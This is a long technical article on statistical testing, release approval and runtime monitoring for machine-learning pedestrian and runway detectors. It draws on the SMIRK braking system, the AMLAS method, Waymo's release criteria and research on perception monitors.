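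Proving compliance doesn't need that correction. If every group has to pass at the 5% level, a detector that breaks the limit in even one group has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. This rule requires more data, at least 20 × 42 = 840 encounters, and a good detector may still fail a group by chance. Under either rule, the testers have to list the groups before they see any results, or somebody can choose groups that make the detector look better.

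Reusing a test set until a model passes is a less obvious problem. If a team submits 20 versions that are all just outside the limit, and each is tested on fresh data with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is again 64%. With a single test set, similar versions tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that figure. But a team that can see which images it failed will work on those images, and its score will improve faster than its detector does. Checking incoming fleet data every week until an alarm sounds similarly raises the chance of a false alarm.

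The remedy is to have people outside the development team keep the test set, report only "pass" or "fail", and decide the number of attempts in advance. With five attempts, each is allowed a 1% risk of a false pass instead of 5%, which raises the smallest possible test for a 7% limit from 42 encounters to 64. Once developers have seen the failures, that data becomes training material, and the next decision needs a new test set.

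Finally, the test data may not resemble what the system meets in operation. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, advise testers to find difficult cases and add them to the test set. They expect measured performance to drop, as it did for both of their examples, a stop-sign recogniser and a system that finds railway tracks. This is a good way to find faults, but the miss rate on a deliberately difficult set doesn't estimate the miss rate in operation. A gate therefore needs either a separate representative sample or a weight for each condition.

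The weight given to each test condition can change whether the detector appears to meet its specification. Suppose the original test had 500 encounters by day, with 10 misses, and 500 at dusk, with 70. If 95% of the driving is by day, the expected miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 14% = 2.6%. If half of it is at dusk, the rate is 8%. When the two conditions are analyzed separately, the daytime miss rate has an upper bound of about 3.4% and the dusk miss rate has a lower bound of about 11.5%. If the testers had named these conditions in advance, either burden of proof would now lead to permitting the detector by day and blocking it at dusk.

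Reweighting the test results cannot make up for a condition that nobody tested. If 3% of the driving is in fog and the test set contains no fog, a cautious assessor has to assume that the detector misses everyone in fog, which adds three percentage points to its miss rate.

### Using what the assessor already believes

Bayesian inference gives the probability that a detector complies, which a confidence bound doesn't. It needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible miss rates before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, if the detector misses 80 of 1,000 encounters, the probability that its true miss rate is 7% or lower is 10%.

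Now suppose that an earlier version missed 50 people in 1,000 encounters, and the assessor counts those results in full as evidence about the new version. The probability of compliance rises to about 80%, although neither the new detector nor its test results have changed. A developer with a favourable history stands to gain from such a prior.

Conservative Bayesian inference limits the room for choice. The assessor states only a belief that they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering target". The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the lowest final confidence. In a test without failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on the target rate ε and the rest at the limit *p* or barely above it. As Zhao and colleagues show, the confidence after *n* successes is then:

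θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

With the 7% limit and a target of 2%, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the detector meets the target needs 15 encounters without a miss to reach 95% confidence that it meets the limit. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs 99, and the ordinary formula gives 42.

For fatal events, with a target 100 times better than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues get 69 million miles for the confident assessor and 476 million for the doubtful one. The difference comes entirely from beliefs formed before road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest grounding those beliefs in simulation and in simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. That is reasonable for a backup braking system but much harder for the neural network itself, because nobody has a comparable way of verifying it.

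Under this method, changing a system can greatly increase the testing it needs. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and its developer then updates the software. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million further miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than the original version did. This is because the assessor has replaced 90% confidence in a demanding target with the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Anyone who claims that a fix worked faces the same difficulty.

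Even a worst-case calculation can be too optimistic if the records lack detail. A safety monitor can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and many logs would record both only as failures. Salako and Muhammad considered a monitor that fails once after a very long run of successes. In one comparison, an analysis that separated the two kinds of failure required about 10¹³ further successes to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that did not. With weaker prior knowledge, no number of successes was enough. A gate's logs should therefore record the type of every failure.

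Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a model designed for machine-learning classifiers. It divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell *i* it estimates Opᵢ, the probability that the next input in operation falls there, and λᵢ, the classifier's error rate within the cell. The overall probability of an error is:

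λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

This includes the weighting by conditions in the estimate. It also tests variations around each known example, which are not part of a plain test score. In a demonstration that used points on a square instead of images, the test error was 1.8%, but the model's estimate of λ was only 0.49%.

That lower figure depends on many assumptions, seven of which Dong and colleagues list. The data must represent operation, and they concede that training data often doesn't, because developers balance it across categories. Each cell must have a single correct label, with inputs spread evenly inside it, and the estimates must be independent. When a cell contains no labelled data, the model uses the classifier's majority answer as the true label, which assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.

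A detector that misses everyone at dusk breaks that last assumption. In a dusk cell without labelled data, the model would count every miss as a correct answer. Images have too many cells to check one by one, so for them the method samples regions around existing data and assumes that this sampling is the main source of uncertainty. It therefore leaves out conditions that are missing from the data.

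The demonstration's published figures are inconsistent. The upper bound on λ is given as 0.490%, barely above the estimate, and the variance as 0.000004. But the study's own formula uses the standard deviation, and with that variance it gives a bound of about 0.9%. Either the published bound is wrong or the figures given as variances are really standard deviations. A gate with a limit of 0.5% would pass the classifier if the bound is 0.490% and block it if the bound is about 0.9%.

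### Putting a price on each mistake

A probability of compliance still doesn't tell the gate what to do. Let *q* be the probability that the detector is out of specification. If use continues, the expected cost of a mistake is *q* times *C*(continue), the extra harm done by a detector that doesn't comply. If the gate blocks, the expected cost is (1 − *q*) times *C*(block), the benefit lost by stopping a detector that does comply. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

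*q* × *C*(continue) > (1 − *q*) × *C*(block)

which is the same as *q* > *C*(block) / [*C*(block) + *C*(continue)].

With 80 misses in 1,000 and a uniform prior, *q* is 90%. The rule blocks the detector unless blocking it unnecessarily would be more than nine times as bad as wrongly letting it continue.

Each burden of proof implies a judgment about how much worse one wrong decision is than the other, and it is better to discuss that judgment openly. Requiring a 95% probability of compliance means blocking the system whenever *q*, the probability that it fails the specification, exceeds 5%. This makes sense if wrongly continuing is 19 times as bad as wrongly blocking. Requiring a 95% probability of failure before blocking makes sense if the reverse is true. A confidence level is not a probability of compliance, but the two are nearly equal with 1,000 encounters and a uniform prior.

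Small changes to the assumed costs can reverse the decision. Suppose a company puts the cost of an unnecessary block at $20 million and the cost of wrongly continuing at $2 million. If there is a 90% chance that the detector fails its specification, the expected costs are $2 million for blocking and $1.8 million for continuing, so the detector stays in use. If someone else puts the cost of wrongly continuing at $3 million, the expected cost of continuing is $2.7 million and the gate blocks the detector. The company can document what a delay costs it, while pedestrians bear most of the harm and have no say in the estimate. Someone who doesn't profit from the system should set both costs before the test results arrive.

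Myers and Saigol leave the tolerable rate for each level of severity to regulators, who would consider the views of those affected. For some requirements, however, they tolerate no failures. For example, a single collision fails the system if every other road user behaves reasonably, however many other runs succeed.

Some regulators go further and don't allow savings to justify added danger. French law, as Dong and colleagues describe it, requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, so an operator can't offset a less safe train with cheaper tickets. British regulators ask whether the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. That test takes cost into account, but only below a maximum level of risk that no saving can justify exceeding. Such limits make sense because the people at risk often haven't agreed to the trade-off and don't share in the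 revenue, and because an inspector can enforce a fixed limit more easily than challenge a company's estimate of its own costs.

A fixed limit still involves a trade-off, because somebody chose 7% instead of zero. Blocking a system can also lead to deaths, as withdrawing the pedestrian braking systems in the IIHS study might. A regulator can reasonably set a ceiling that no benefit can justify exceeding and, below it, use the cost rule to decide how much proof to demand.

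Even there the rule is crude, because it treats miss rates of 7.1% and 40% as the same failure. A better version would add up the harm at each possible miss rate, weighted by the probability of that rate. It would also compare restricting the system's use with stopping it entirely. In the example with 95% daytime driving, a daylight-only rule removes 5% of the driving and prevents more than a quarter of the misses.

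## Approving or refusing a new version before release

Test results affect a release only when someone uses them to permit or refuse a particular version. That decision has six steps. The developer fixes the version and its ODD, then collects the evidence. Reviewers compare the evidence with the acceptance criteria and record the risks that remain open. Someone with the authority to refuse then decides, and sets conditions on any approval. The order matters because evidence about an earlier version may not hold for this one, and anyone who has already seen the results can write the criteria to fit them.

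### Fixing what is up for approval

According to *Safe to Deploy*, the driverless taxi company Waymo requires a review for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. Each review covers a specific combination of hardware and software, in a specific vehicle and for a specific service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the company's approval guidelines, also includes the operational design domain (ODD), the cities and the size of the deployment in its definition of what is reviewed.

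The installed version of a neural network may not be identical to the version that was tested. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe a road-sign detector that developers train with one software library and install in the car with a lighter one. The conversion stores the network's weights at lower precision, so the network in the car differs slightly from the one that passed the tests. The paper's remedy is to repeat the verification on the car's own hardware.

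### How AMLAS builds the evidence

The road-sign detector is the worked example for AMLAS, the University of York method that SMIRK's developers used. AMLAS has six stages, and developers add a part to the component's safety case at the end of each.

| Stage | What it produces |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The safety requirements that fall to the component, given the system and environment around it |
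| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, which experts or simulations check against the original ones |
| 3. Data | Justified data requirements, and separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | A chosen model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers never used, with a justification of that data |
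| 6. Deployment | A log of assumptions, a check of the installed hardware and software, and integration test results |

If a model fails its internal tests, the team returns to the start of stage 4 and trains another. If it fails in stage 5, the developers may have to go back further. They look for the conditions in which the model failed, decide whether to change the robustness requirements in stage 2, and collect more data in stage 3. Problems found in use can send them back to stage 1. Paterson and colleagues report that this happened with a decision-support tool for prostate cancer, after a hazard emerged that the original analysis had not listed. The tool could classify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

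The return to stage 2 is the one that can weaken a gate, because it lets a team change the requirements. If the detector fails in fog, the team can specify the fog more precisely and gather more foggy images. It can also relax the fog requirement, and the same detector will then pass. Teams following AMLAS justify each requirement, so a team that relaxed one would at least leave a record.

Paterson and colleagues suggest finding the fog density at which the detector drops below its minimum score. In their illustration, this density is 0.5 on an artificial scale. If fog in normal operation never gets denser than that, the developers can argue that the requirement holds. Otherwise they have to improve the detector or narrow the ODD. A narrower ODD needs a limit in metres of visibility, because a car can't measure fog on the artificial scale.

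AMLAS produces a safety case for whoever decides on deployment, but leaves the organisation to determine who that is and what happens when the safety argument is weak.

### SMIRK's results, requirement by requirement

SMIRK's developers completed all six stages of AMLAS, so their published results show what a reviewer would have at release. Engineers who had not helped build the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The pedestrians in these images were three figures that had not been used to develop the network: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male road worker.

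The developers reported results for the network alone and with its filter, which rejects images unlike the training data so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
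| Five-image sequences with more than one miss | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The component also met its other two limits easily. Its largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the limit was 50 cm. Its slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds, or about 19 images per second, and the requirement was 10.

Neither configuration in the table meets every limit. The network alone produces too many false positives. The filter fixes that, but it also rejects people, which pushes the sequences over the written limit of 1%. It rejected 2,762 pedestrians the network had correctly found, all within 50 metres of the car, which raised misses at that range from 165 to 2,927.

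The developers looked closely at children, whom they considered the most troublesome group. The component missed about 6% of the images of the boy, but nearly all of those misses were beyond 80 metres, where the requirements no longer apply. Within 50 metres the miss rate was 0.81%, and the developers concluded that the component met the requirements even for this group.

The filter rejected the road worker far more often than the other two pedestrians. Of the 2,762 images in which it rejected a pedestrian, 2,546 showed him, 203 showed the boy and 13 showed the woman. The developers did not publish his miss rate within 50 metres, but their other results allow a close estimate. He accounts for about 2,590 of the 2,927 misses at that range. All three pedestrians went through the same scenarios, so he should appear in about a third of the roughly 87,000 images of pedestrians there. His miss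 rate is therefore about 9%, which is over the 7% limit. The woman's miss rate across all distances was 0.13%.

A gate that applied the 7% limit to each figure would have refused this version or kept it away from roadworks. The component's miss rate was even higher for people partly outside the picture, at 22% with the filter and 16% without it. The developers logged this as an expected weakness.

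The car did not hit the road worker in any of the four simulated whole-car tests that included him, but this is limited evidence that it reliably brakes for him. A car that failed to brake for him in 9% of encounters would still avoid hitting him in all four about two-thirds of the time. The design also makes a wrong rejection more serious, because once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps treating it as an anomaly in later frames.

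### From the results to the safety claim

The safety case starts from the claim that the pedestrian component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. The developers divide this into two claims, that the component identifies pedestrians when the radar predicts a collision and that it rejects input that doesn't resemble the training data. The test results support the first claim and the filter supports the second. Further claims cover the independence of the testers, the quality of the data and whether the test platform represents the real one. The last is easy to argue because the system runs only in a simulator. When the filter rejects an object, the car doesn't brake and leaves the driver to respond. The developers conclude that they have shown sufficient evidence that the component is safe within its ODD.

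Leaving it to the driver is a reasonable response to a traffic cone but a poor one to a road worker, because the car was supposed to help in exactly those cases where the driver hasn't reacted. In their argument, the developers don't compare the pedestrians missed because of the filter with the false alarms it prevents, although that trade-off is the main thing a reviewer needs to judge. They did publish enough detail for an outsider to find the weak claim and calculate the trade-off, which is more than most companies offer.

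### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has to approve or refuse new versions for cars with no driver to fall back on. Its reviewers ask whether a release shows "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in industry standards, and they judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the developers have done what they can. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
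|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, by probability and worst plausible harm |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement passes its checks, and the risk from those that don't |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, scored against a reference driver |
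| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, against target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and predicted compliance on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
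| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs from roads and simulation, each rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Missing or poorly covered requirements, and progress in resolving them |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, with the option of suspending service |

The reference driver for collision avoidance is a model that Waymo calls NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist.

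None of the twelve is specifically about perception, though a requirement on the detector would count under verification and validation. Under the others, a worsened detector would show up only if the whole car drove worse in the tests, and a cautious planner can compensate for a weak detector in some situations but not all.

### Who can refuse, and on what grounds

The review has three tiers. Each evaluation method has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews those reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which approves the targets beforehand, then approves or refuses the release. The owners and the committee can recommend against a release, but Favarò and colleagues describe no veto for either, so the power to refuse lies with the board.

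Reviewers compare each criterion with its target and then form an overall judgment, because Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to combine risks from such different sources into one number. They write that a failing indicator seldom amounts to unreasonable risk by itself and that no criterion has formal priority over the others. But a single event can block a release or restrict a service that is already running, and they report that both have happened.

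Overall judgment is a looser gate than a list of pass marks, but it can be justified because the criteria are not equally mature. Waymo often introduces a new criterion for information only and makes it part of the formal review later. A rigid pass mark on an untested metric could hold back a version that is safer than the one on the road. However, overall judgment also allows a strong result on one criterion to offset a weak result on another. A good average collision rate would be a bad reason to accept a detector that misses road workers. It would probably be better to set a few minimum requirements that every version must meet, regardless of its other results, and then apply overall judgment to the versions that meet them.

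The board also decides how a release goes out. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, introduce the version to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage, or allot more of it to some cities than others. A mileage cap limits the damage from a wrong prediction. If the company predicts one serious collision per 10 million miles and allows 2 million, it expects 0.2 collisions before the next decision. If the true rate is ten times higher, the expected number is two, and the company has a chance to notice the error before the fleet grows. But the cap doesn't reduce the risk each passing car poses to a person in a crosswalk, so it can't justify a risk that would be unreasonable on one mile.

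This account comes entirely from Waymo's own staff. Outsiders can look for gaps in the criteria, but they can't check from the guidelines whether a given release met its targets, because Favarò and colleagues leave the targets out. They say that industry and regulators still have to agree on minimum benchmarks. The guidelines also include no scores for any release, no count of refusals and no list of the risks that were still open when the board approved a release. A separate team writes the safety case and a further reviewer checks it for bias, but both are internal. Waymo presents the publication as the first in the industry with this level of detail. That may well be true, but the public still has to trust the company on whether the gate has ever stopped anything important.

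### No worse than the last version

The acceptance criteria can set a fixed limit, or they can require the new version to be no worse than the old one. Either rule can approve a version that should be refused. If the old detector misses 2% of pedestrians and the new one misses 6%, the new one passes a 7% limit although it misses three times as many people. It would fail the comparison with the old version. But if the old detector misses 12% and the new one misses 11%, the new one passes the comparison although it misses too many pedestrians to be used on the road.

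Comparing each new version only with the previous one can also let performance decline gradually. Reviewers have to allow a margin because nobody can prove that two miss rates are exactly equal. With a margin of half a percentage point, ten releases in a row could each pass while the miss rate climbs from 2% to 7%. Also comparing each candidate with the best earlier version prevents this.

Waymo combines the two approaches. It compares predicted collision rates with a human benchmark and looks for regressions, places where a new release does worse than earlier ones. Waymo's "hillclimbing report", a further set of metrics, tracks changes from release to release, but reviewers use it only as supplementary information.

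Either rule can miss a regression if it looks only at the total. Suppose both versions go through the same 10,000 encounters:

| | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Day, 9,000 encounters | 270 (3%) | 180 (2%) |
| Dusk, 1,000 encounters | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) |
| All encounters | 330 (3.3%) | 300 (3%) |

The new version passes both rules because the average has improved and is well under 7%, but at dusk it misses twice as many people as before. A 7% limit for each condition would catch this case but not a rise from 3% to 6%, so reviewers also need to compare the new version with the old one in each condition. In a real case, SMIRK's filter improved the false-positive rate and kept the overall miss rate within its limit, but the road worker became much harder for the car to detect.

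Running both versions on the same recordings makes regressions easier to prove. Suppose the old detector misses 18 people in 1,000 encounters and the new one misses 30. If each ran on different encounters, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large in the same direction just over 5% of the time. If both ran on the same encounters, the misses might overlap, with 12 people missed by both versions, 6 only by the old one and 18 only by the new one. Equally good versions should split those 24 disagreements about evenly, and the chance of 18 or more going against the new version would be 1.1%. This method works less well for a whole car than for a detector, because a car that brakes earlier would have recorded different images from then on.

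A ban on every regression would be too strict. Across dozens of test conditions, some results will look slightly worse by chance, and a version that saves many people by day but performs slightly worse at dusk might be worth releasing. The company can often avoid this trade-off by releasing the new version for daylight use only. If it accepts the trade-off, it should say so in writing, because people who walk at dusk will face more risk.

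### How a refusal becomes an approval

A waiver is a recorded decision to release a version even though it fails a requirement. Some such option is necessary because a trivial failure could otherwise delay a release that fixes a dangerous fault.

Under Waymo's criteria, when a requirement fails verification, staff assess the risk, and anything above "very low" goes into the risk management process. If the risk is still above that level after mitigation, it becomes an "escalated issue", which needs review, approval and a deadline for resolving it. As Favarò and colleagues word the criterion, a release could meet it with issues still open, as long as somebody has approved each one and the work to resolve it is on schedule.

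The release decision therefore depends heavily on how each risk is rated. Forty open risks might each cause one collision per 10 million miles and each be rated very low, but together they would cause one every 250,000 miles. The predicted collision rate should include some of that total, but only from situations that occurred in the tests or in earlier driving.

Schedule pressure can influence these ratings. Refusing a version has immediate, visible consequences, such as a late launch, while the harm from approving it is uncertain and may never come. Waymo typically assigns new capabilities to particular releases months ahead, so other teams have probably planned around the date by the time of the review. Without anyone overruling the reviewers, someone can rate a risk one step lower, extend a deadline, or decide that an awkward metric is not yet mature enough to count. The guidelines give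 no sign that this happens at Waymo, but an outsider could not tell if it did.

Independent review and criteria set in advance are the usual safeguards against pressure on release decisions. Waymo has both in some form. It sets or reconfirms its targets through a separate process before each evaluation, and its safety case team is independent of the people who run the evaluations. These safeguards help because changing a target then requires a deliberate, traceable decision. They are limited, however, because the same board approves both the targets and the release, and product staff take part alongside safety staff at every tier.

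SMIRK had written limits, separate engineers to do the testing, and no launch deadline. Even so, the verification concluded that all requirements were met, with 2.3% of sequences in breach of a 1% limit. Nobody noticed that a waiver was needed, so none was granted. An independent reviewer must therefore check the results against the original wording of each requirement, and needs the power to refuse the release when they don't match.

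Where a waiver is justified, its terms can keep it from becoming permanent. It should name the failed requirement, carry the signature of someone outside the project, and restrict use in the condition where the component fails. It should also set an expiry date and specify what happens if the failure remains. For example, if the component still fails at dusk on that date, the cars stop driving at dusk unless someone signs the waiver again.

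## Stopping the component while the system is running

A release board that approves a detector for use only in daylight relies on a runtime monitor in the car to detect dusk. The monitor has only indirect signs of trouble, and the gate has a few seconds to respond safely to an uncertain sign.

### One frame through the gate

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a bank of fog. Its camera delivers ten images a second, and each image goes through the same steps.

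1. **Sensor check.** Software confirms that the image arrived on time, differs from the last one and shows no sign of dirt on the lens.
2. **ODD check.** The car compares measured conditions, such as light, speed and position, with the limits of its approval.
3. **OOD check.** A monitor compares the image with the data on which developers trained the detector.
4. **Detection.** The detector runs and reports any pedestrians.
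5. **Output check.** Other software compares the report with the radar, with physical limits and with earlier frames.
6. **Decision.** The gate accepts the output, rejects it, slows the car or ends the trip.
7. **Fallback.** If the gate ends the trip, a separate function brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested steps 2 to 5 in roughly this order for camera-based aircraft landing. The ODD and OOD checks don't need the detector's output, so they can reject an image before the detector runs.

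SMIRK, the simulated braking system, instead runs its anomaly detector and plausibility rules only after its pedestrian detector has reported someone. These checks can cancel braking but can't start it. If the detector misses a pedestrian, no monitor examines the image. SMIRK's gate therefore protects against ghost braking but not against missed pedestrians. A driverless car would have to treat a rejected image as a sign that the road ahead may be occupied.

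### Seven seconds to a standstill

Designers can calculate the response deadline from the detector's range. The example below uses SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, its 80-metre range and its ten images a second. The other figures are illustrative, including firm braking at 3 m/s².

| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags three images in a row | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| The software decides and the brakes respond | 0.4 s | 8 m |
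| The car brakes to a standstill | 6.5 s | 63 m |
| Total | 7.2 s | 77 m |

This leaves 3 metres to spare, but only if the detector still works at 80 metres when the monitor reacts. If fog has already cut its range to 50 metres, the car can stop in time only from 55 km/h or less. At a range of 20 metres, the limit is 33 km/h. A gate that slows the car as visibility falls is therefore much safer than one that does nothing until visibility reaches a minimum and then stops the car. (Satellite navigation for aircraft has a comparable deadline, the longest permitted delay between a fault and the alarm.)

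Stopping may not achieve the minimal risk condition either, because a car that stops in its lane in fog can be hit from behind. If the nearest safe place is 300 metres away and the car drives there at 30 km/h, it needs another 36 seconds. During that time, it must rely on a detector that has just failed the gate to process about 360 more images.

### What each kind of monitor misses

| Monitor | What it examines | What it misses |
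|---|---|---|
| ODD monitor | Measured conditions against approved limits | Errors within those limits, and conditions that no sensor measures |
| Input anomaly detection | Whether the image resembles the training data | Errors on familiar images |
| Uncertainty estimate | How sure the network is of its output | Confident errors |
| Consistency check | Agreement with other sensors, physical limits or earlier frames | Plausible errors, and people whom no sensor reports |
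| Rules over time | Whether events follow a required order | Errors that break no rule |

Uncertainty estimates are attractive because they need little extra equipment. The simplest method rejects any output whose confidence score is below a threshold, but networks often give very high scores to wrong outputs. Developers can also run several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, which helps only if the networks don't share the same gaps. If all of them were trained on daytime images, they may well all misclassify a dark road as empty. A detector also scores only the objects it reports, so the monitor has no score for a person the detector misses.

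A consistency check could have helped in the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, where the system kept changing its classification of the woman it was tracking. Dario and colleagues describe monitors that detect these changes, and objects that vanish between frames. But an alarm alone would not have saved her, because Uber had left hard emergency braking to the operator. The monitor would also have had to trigger a response, such as slowing the car for any tracked object in the road whose label keeps changing.

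To check a rule about events over time, a car or robot usually has to recognise each event in the rule. For example, checking that a robot "holds the object until it is over the box" requires a reliable detector for "holding", and that detector can also fail. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra detector by comparing camera images with reference images of the event, which the engineer supplies. A pretrained network converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar scenes have similar numbers. If the distance between the current embedding and the nearest reference embedding is below a threshold, the monitor treats the event as present. Engineers then combine events into rules using "always", "eventually" and "until".

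In the worked example, the rule is that an object must never be grasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Four successive images lie at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the references. Only the fourth, in which the gripper holds the object, exceeds the threshold and breaks the rule.

The threshold determines how the monitor trades misses against false reports. In a simulated navigation task, with the threshold that had the best overall score, the monitor detected 83% of the moments when the robot was at its goal, and 87% of its reports were right. With a more cautious threshold, it detected 93%, but only 79% of its reports were right. For every 100 moments at the goal, misses fell from 17 to 7. False reports roughly doubled, from about 12 to about 25, although Kapoor and colleagues call the loss of precision modest.

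They set the cautious threshold by conformal prediction, which gives a statistical guarantee. For each calibration run, they take the largest distance at which the event was still present. With 99 runs and a tolerated error of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest of those distances. In at least 90% of new runs, on average, the monitor should then recognise the event in every image that shows it. The guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs, a serious limit for a monitor that has to cope with unforeseen conditions.

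On recordings of real robot arms, the method got the order of events right in four of five episodes and failed in the one whose stages had very similar embeddings. Kapoor and colleagues did not test it on road vehicles, where "a person is about to step out" is probably harder to capture in reference images than a closed gripper.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Input anomaly detection is used because a network often does worse on images unlike its training data. However, the network can still give a correct output for an unfamiliar image or a wrong output for a familiar one.

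*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 review from the University of York, illustrates the difference with a traffic-sign recogniser for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few examples for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is common in the data, because of how developers set up the training. An anomaly detector has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. The common sign closely resembles the training data, so the car gets a wrong answer without an alarm.

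The review also lists reasons why images drift from the training data. A camera may blur, a worn mounting may vibrate, or there may be more fog than the designers expected. Developers may also have left gaps in the data because some situations are too dangerous or expensive to record. These causes need different repairs, so developers need a plan for each alarm that covers the immediate action, an assessment of its impact and a way of fixing the cause.

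SMIRK shows the opposite mistake, in which a monitor rejects correct outputs because the image is unfamiliar. Its anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. The first half reduces the input by about 97%, to 1,024 numbers, and the second half reconstructs the image from them. Because so little information gets through, the autoencoder learns to rebuild the kinds of image it saw in training and does worse on others. SMIRK measures the average squared difference between the original and the copy:

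error = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is a value in the original image, *x*′ᵢ is the corresponding value in the copy and *n* is the number of values. If the error exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the image as an anomaly and doesn't brake.

Borg and colleagues chose 0.004 because, at that value, the filter rejected about as many validation images as there were true outliers among them. Matching the two counts doesn't ensure that the rejected images are the outliers or limit how many pedestrians the filter may reject. They also switched the filter off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable. This may help, because a wrong rejection at that distance would leave the driver almost no time to respond.

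On the internal test images used during development, the filter cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and rejected only 20 correctly detected pedestrians, about one in 5,000. On the final verification images, it rejected one in 55. The pedestrians in the training images were three adults in casual or office clothes, and the internal test used two more adults dressed much the same way. The filter most often rejected the road worker, who appeared only in the verification images, probably because of his clothes. The detector had correctly recognised him as a person.

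### The price of catching nine failures in ten

Suppose a detector is wrong in 1% of 10,000 encounters. Its monitor rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones.

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong outputs | 10 | 90 |
| 9,900 correct outputs | 9,702 | 198 |

Only 10 of the 9,712 accepted outputs are wrong, so the error rate among them has fallen from 1% to about 0.1%. But 198 of the 288 alarms, more than two-thirds, are false.

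The monitor prevents 90 failures but causes 198 unnecessary responses, so it reduces harm overall if an unnecessary response does less than 45% of the harm of a failure. That depends on what the car does when the monitor raises an alarm. Slowing down meets the condition easily, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not, which is another reason to restrict before stopping.

As the detector improves, a larger share of the monitor's alarms are false. If the detector fails in only 0.1% of encounters, then over 10,000 encounters the same monitor catches 9 of the 10 failures but also rejects about 200 correct outputs. About 96% of its alarms are then false, and a human supervisor will soon learn to ignore them.

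If the monitor judges each of ten images a second separately, a 2% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every five seconds on average. If the gate waits for three alarms in a row, and the alarms are independent, false alarms trigger it only about every three and a half hours. But three successive wrong outputs would then trigger the gate only 73% of the time, and a vehicle at 70 km/h travels 4 metres while the gate waits for two more images. In practice, false alarms also cluster, because an odd-looking billboard, for example, stays in view for many frames.

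These figures apply when the monitor is equally likely to catch any failure. Suppose that 60 of the 100 failures come from low sun, and that the monitor uses the same dazzled camera and misses all of them. It still catches 90% of the other 40, which is 36, so 64 failures pass instead of 10. The monitor also rejects as many correct outputs as before. Developers who had measured the 90% catch rate by blurring clear images would have had no reason to expect this. Giving the monitor its own sensor makes it less likely to fail at the same time as the component, provided that the sun doesn't dazzle that sensor too.

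### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues measured these trade-offs on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An output counted as correct only if the area shared by the network's box and the runway was at least 70% of their combined area. By this strict measure, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

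They then added three monitors. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approved approach path. The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and number of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data. The third monitor checks numbers inside the network, just before its output, and rejects those outside the range seen in correct detections.

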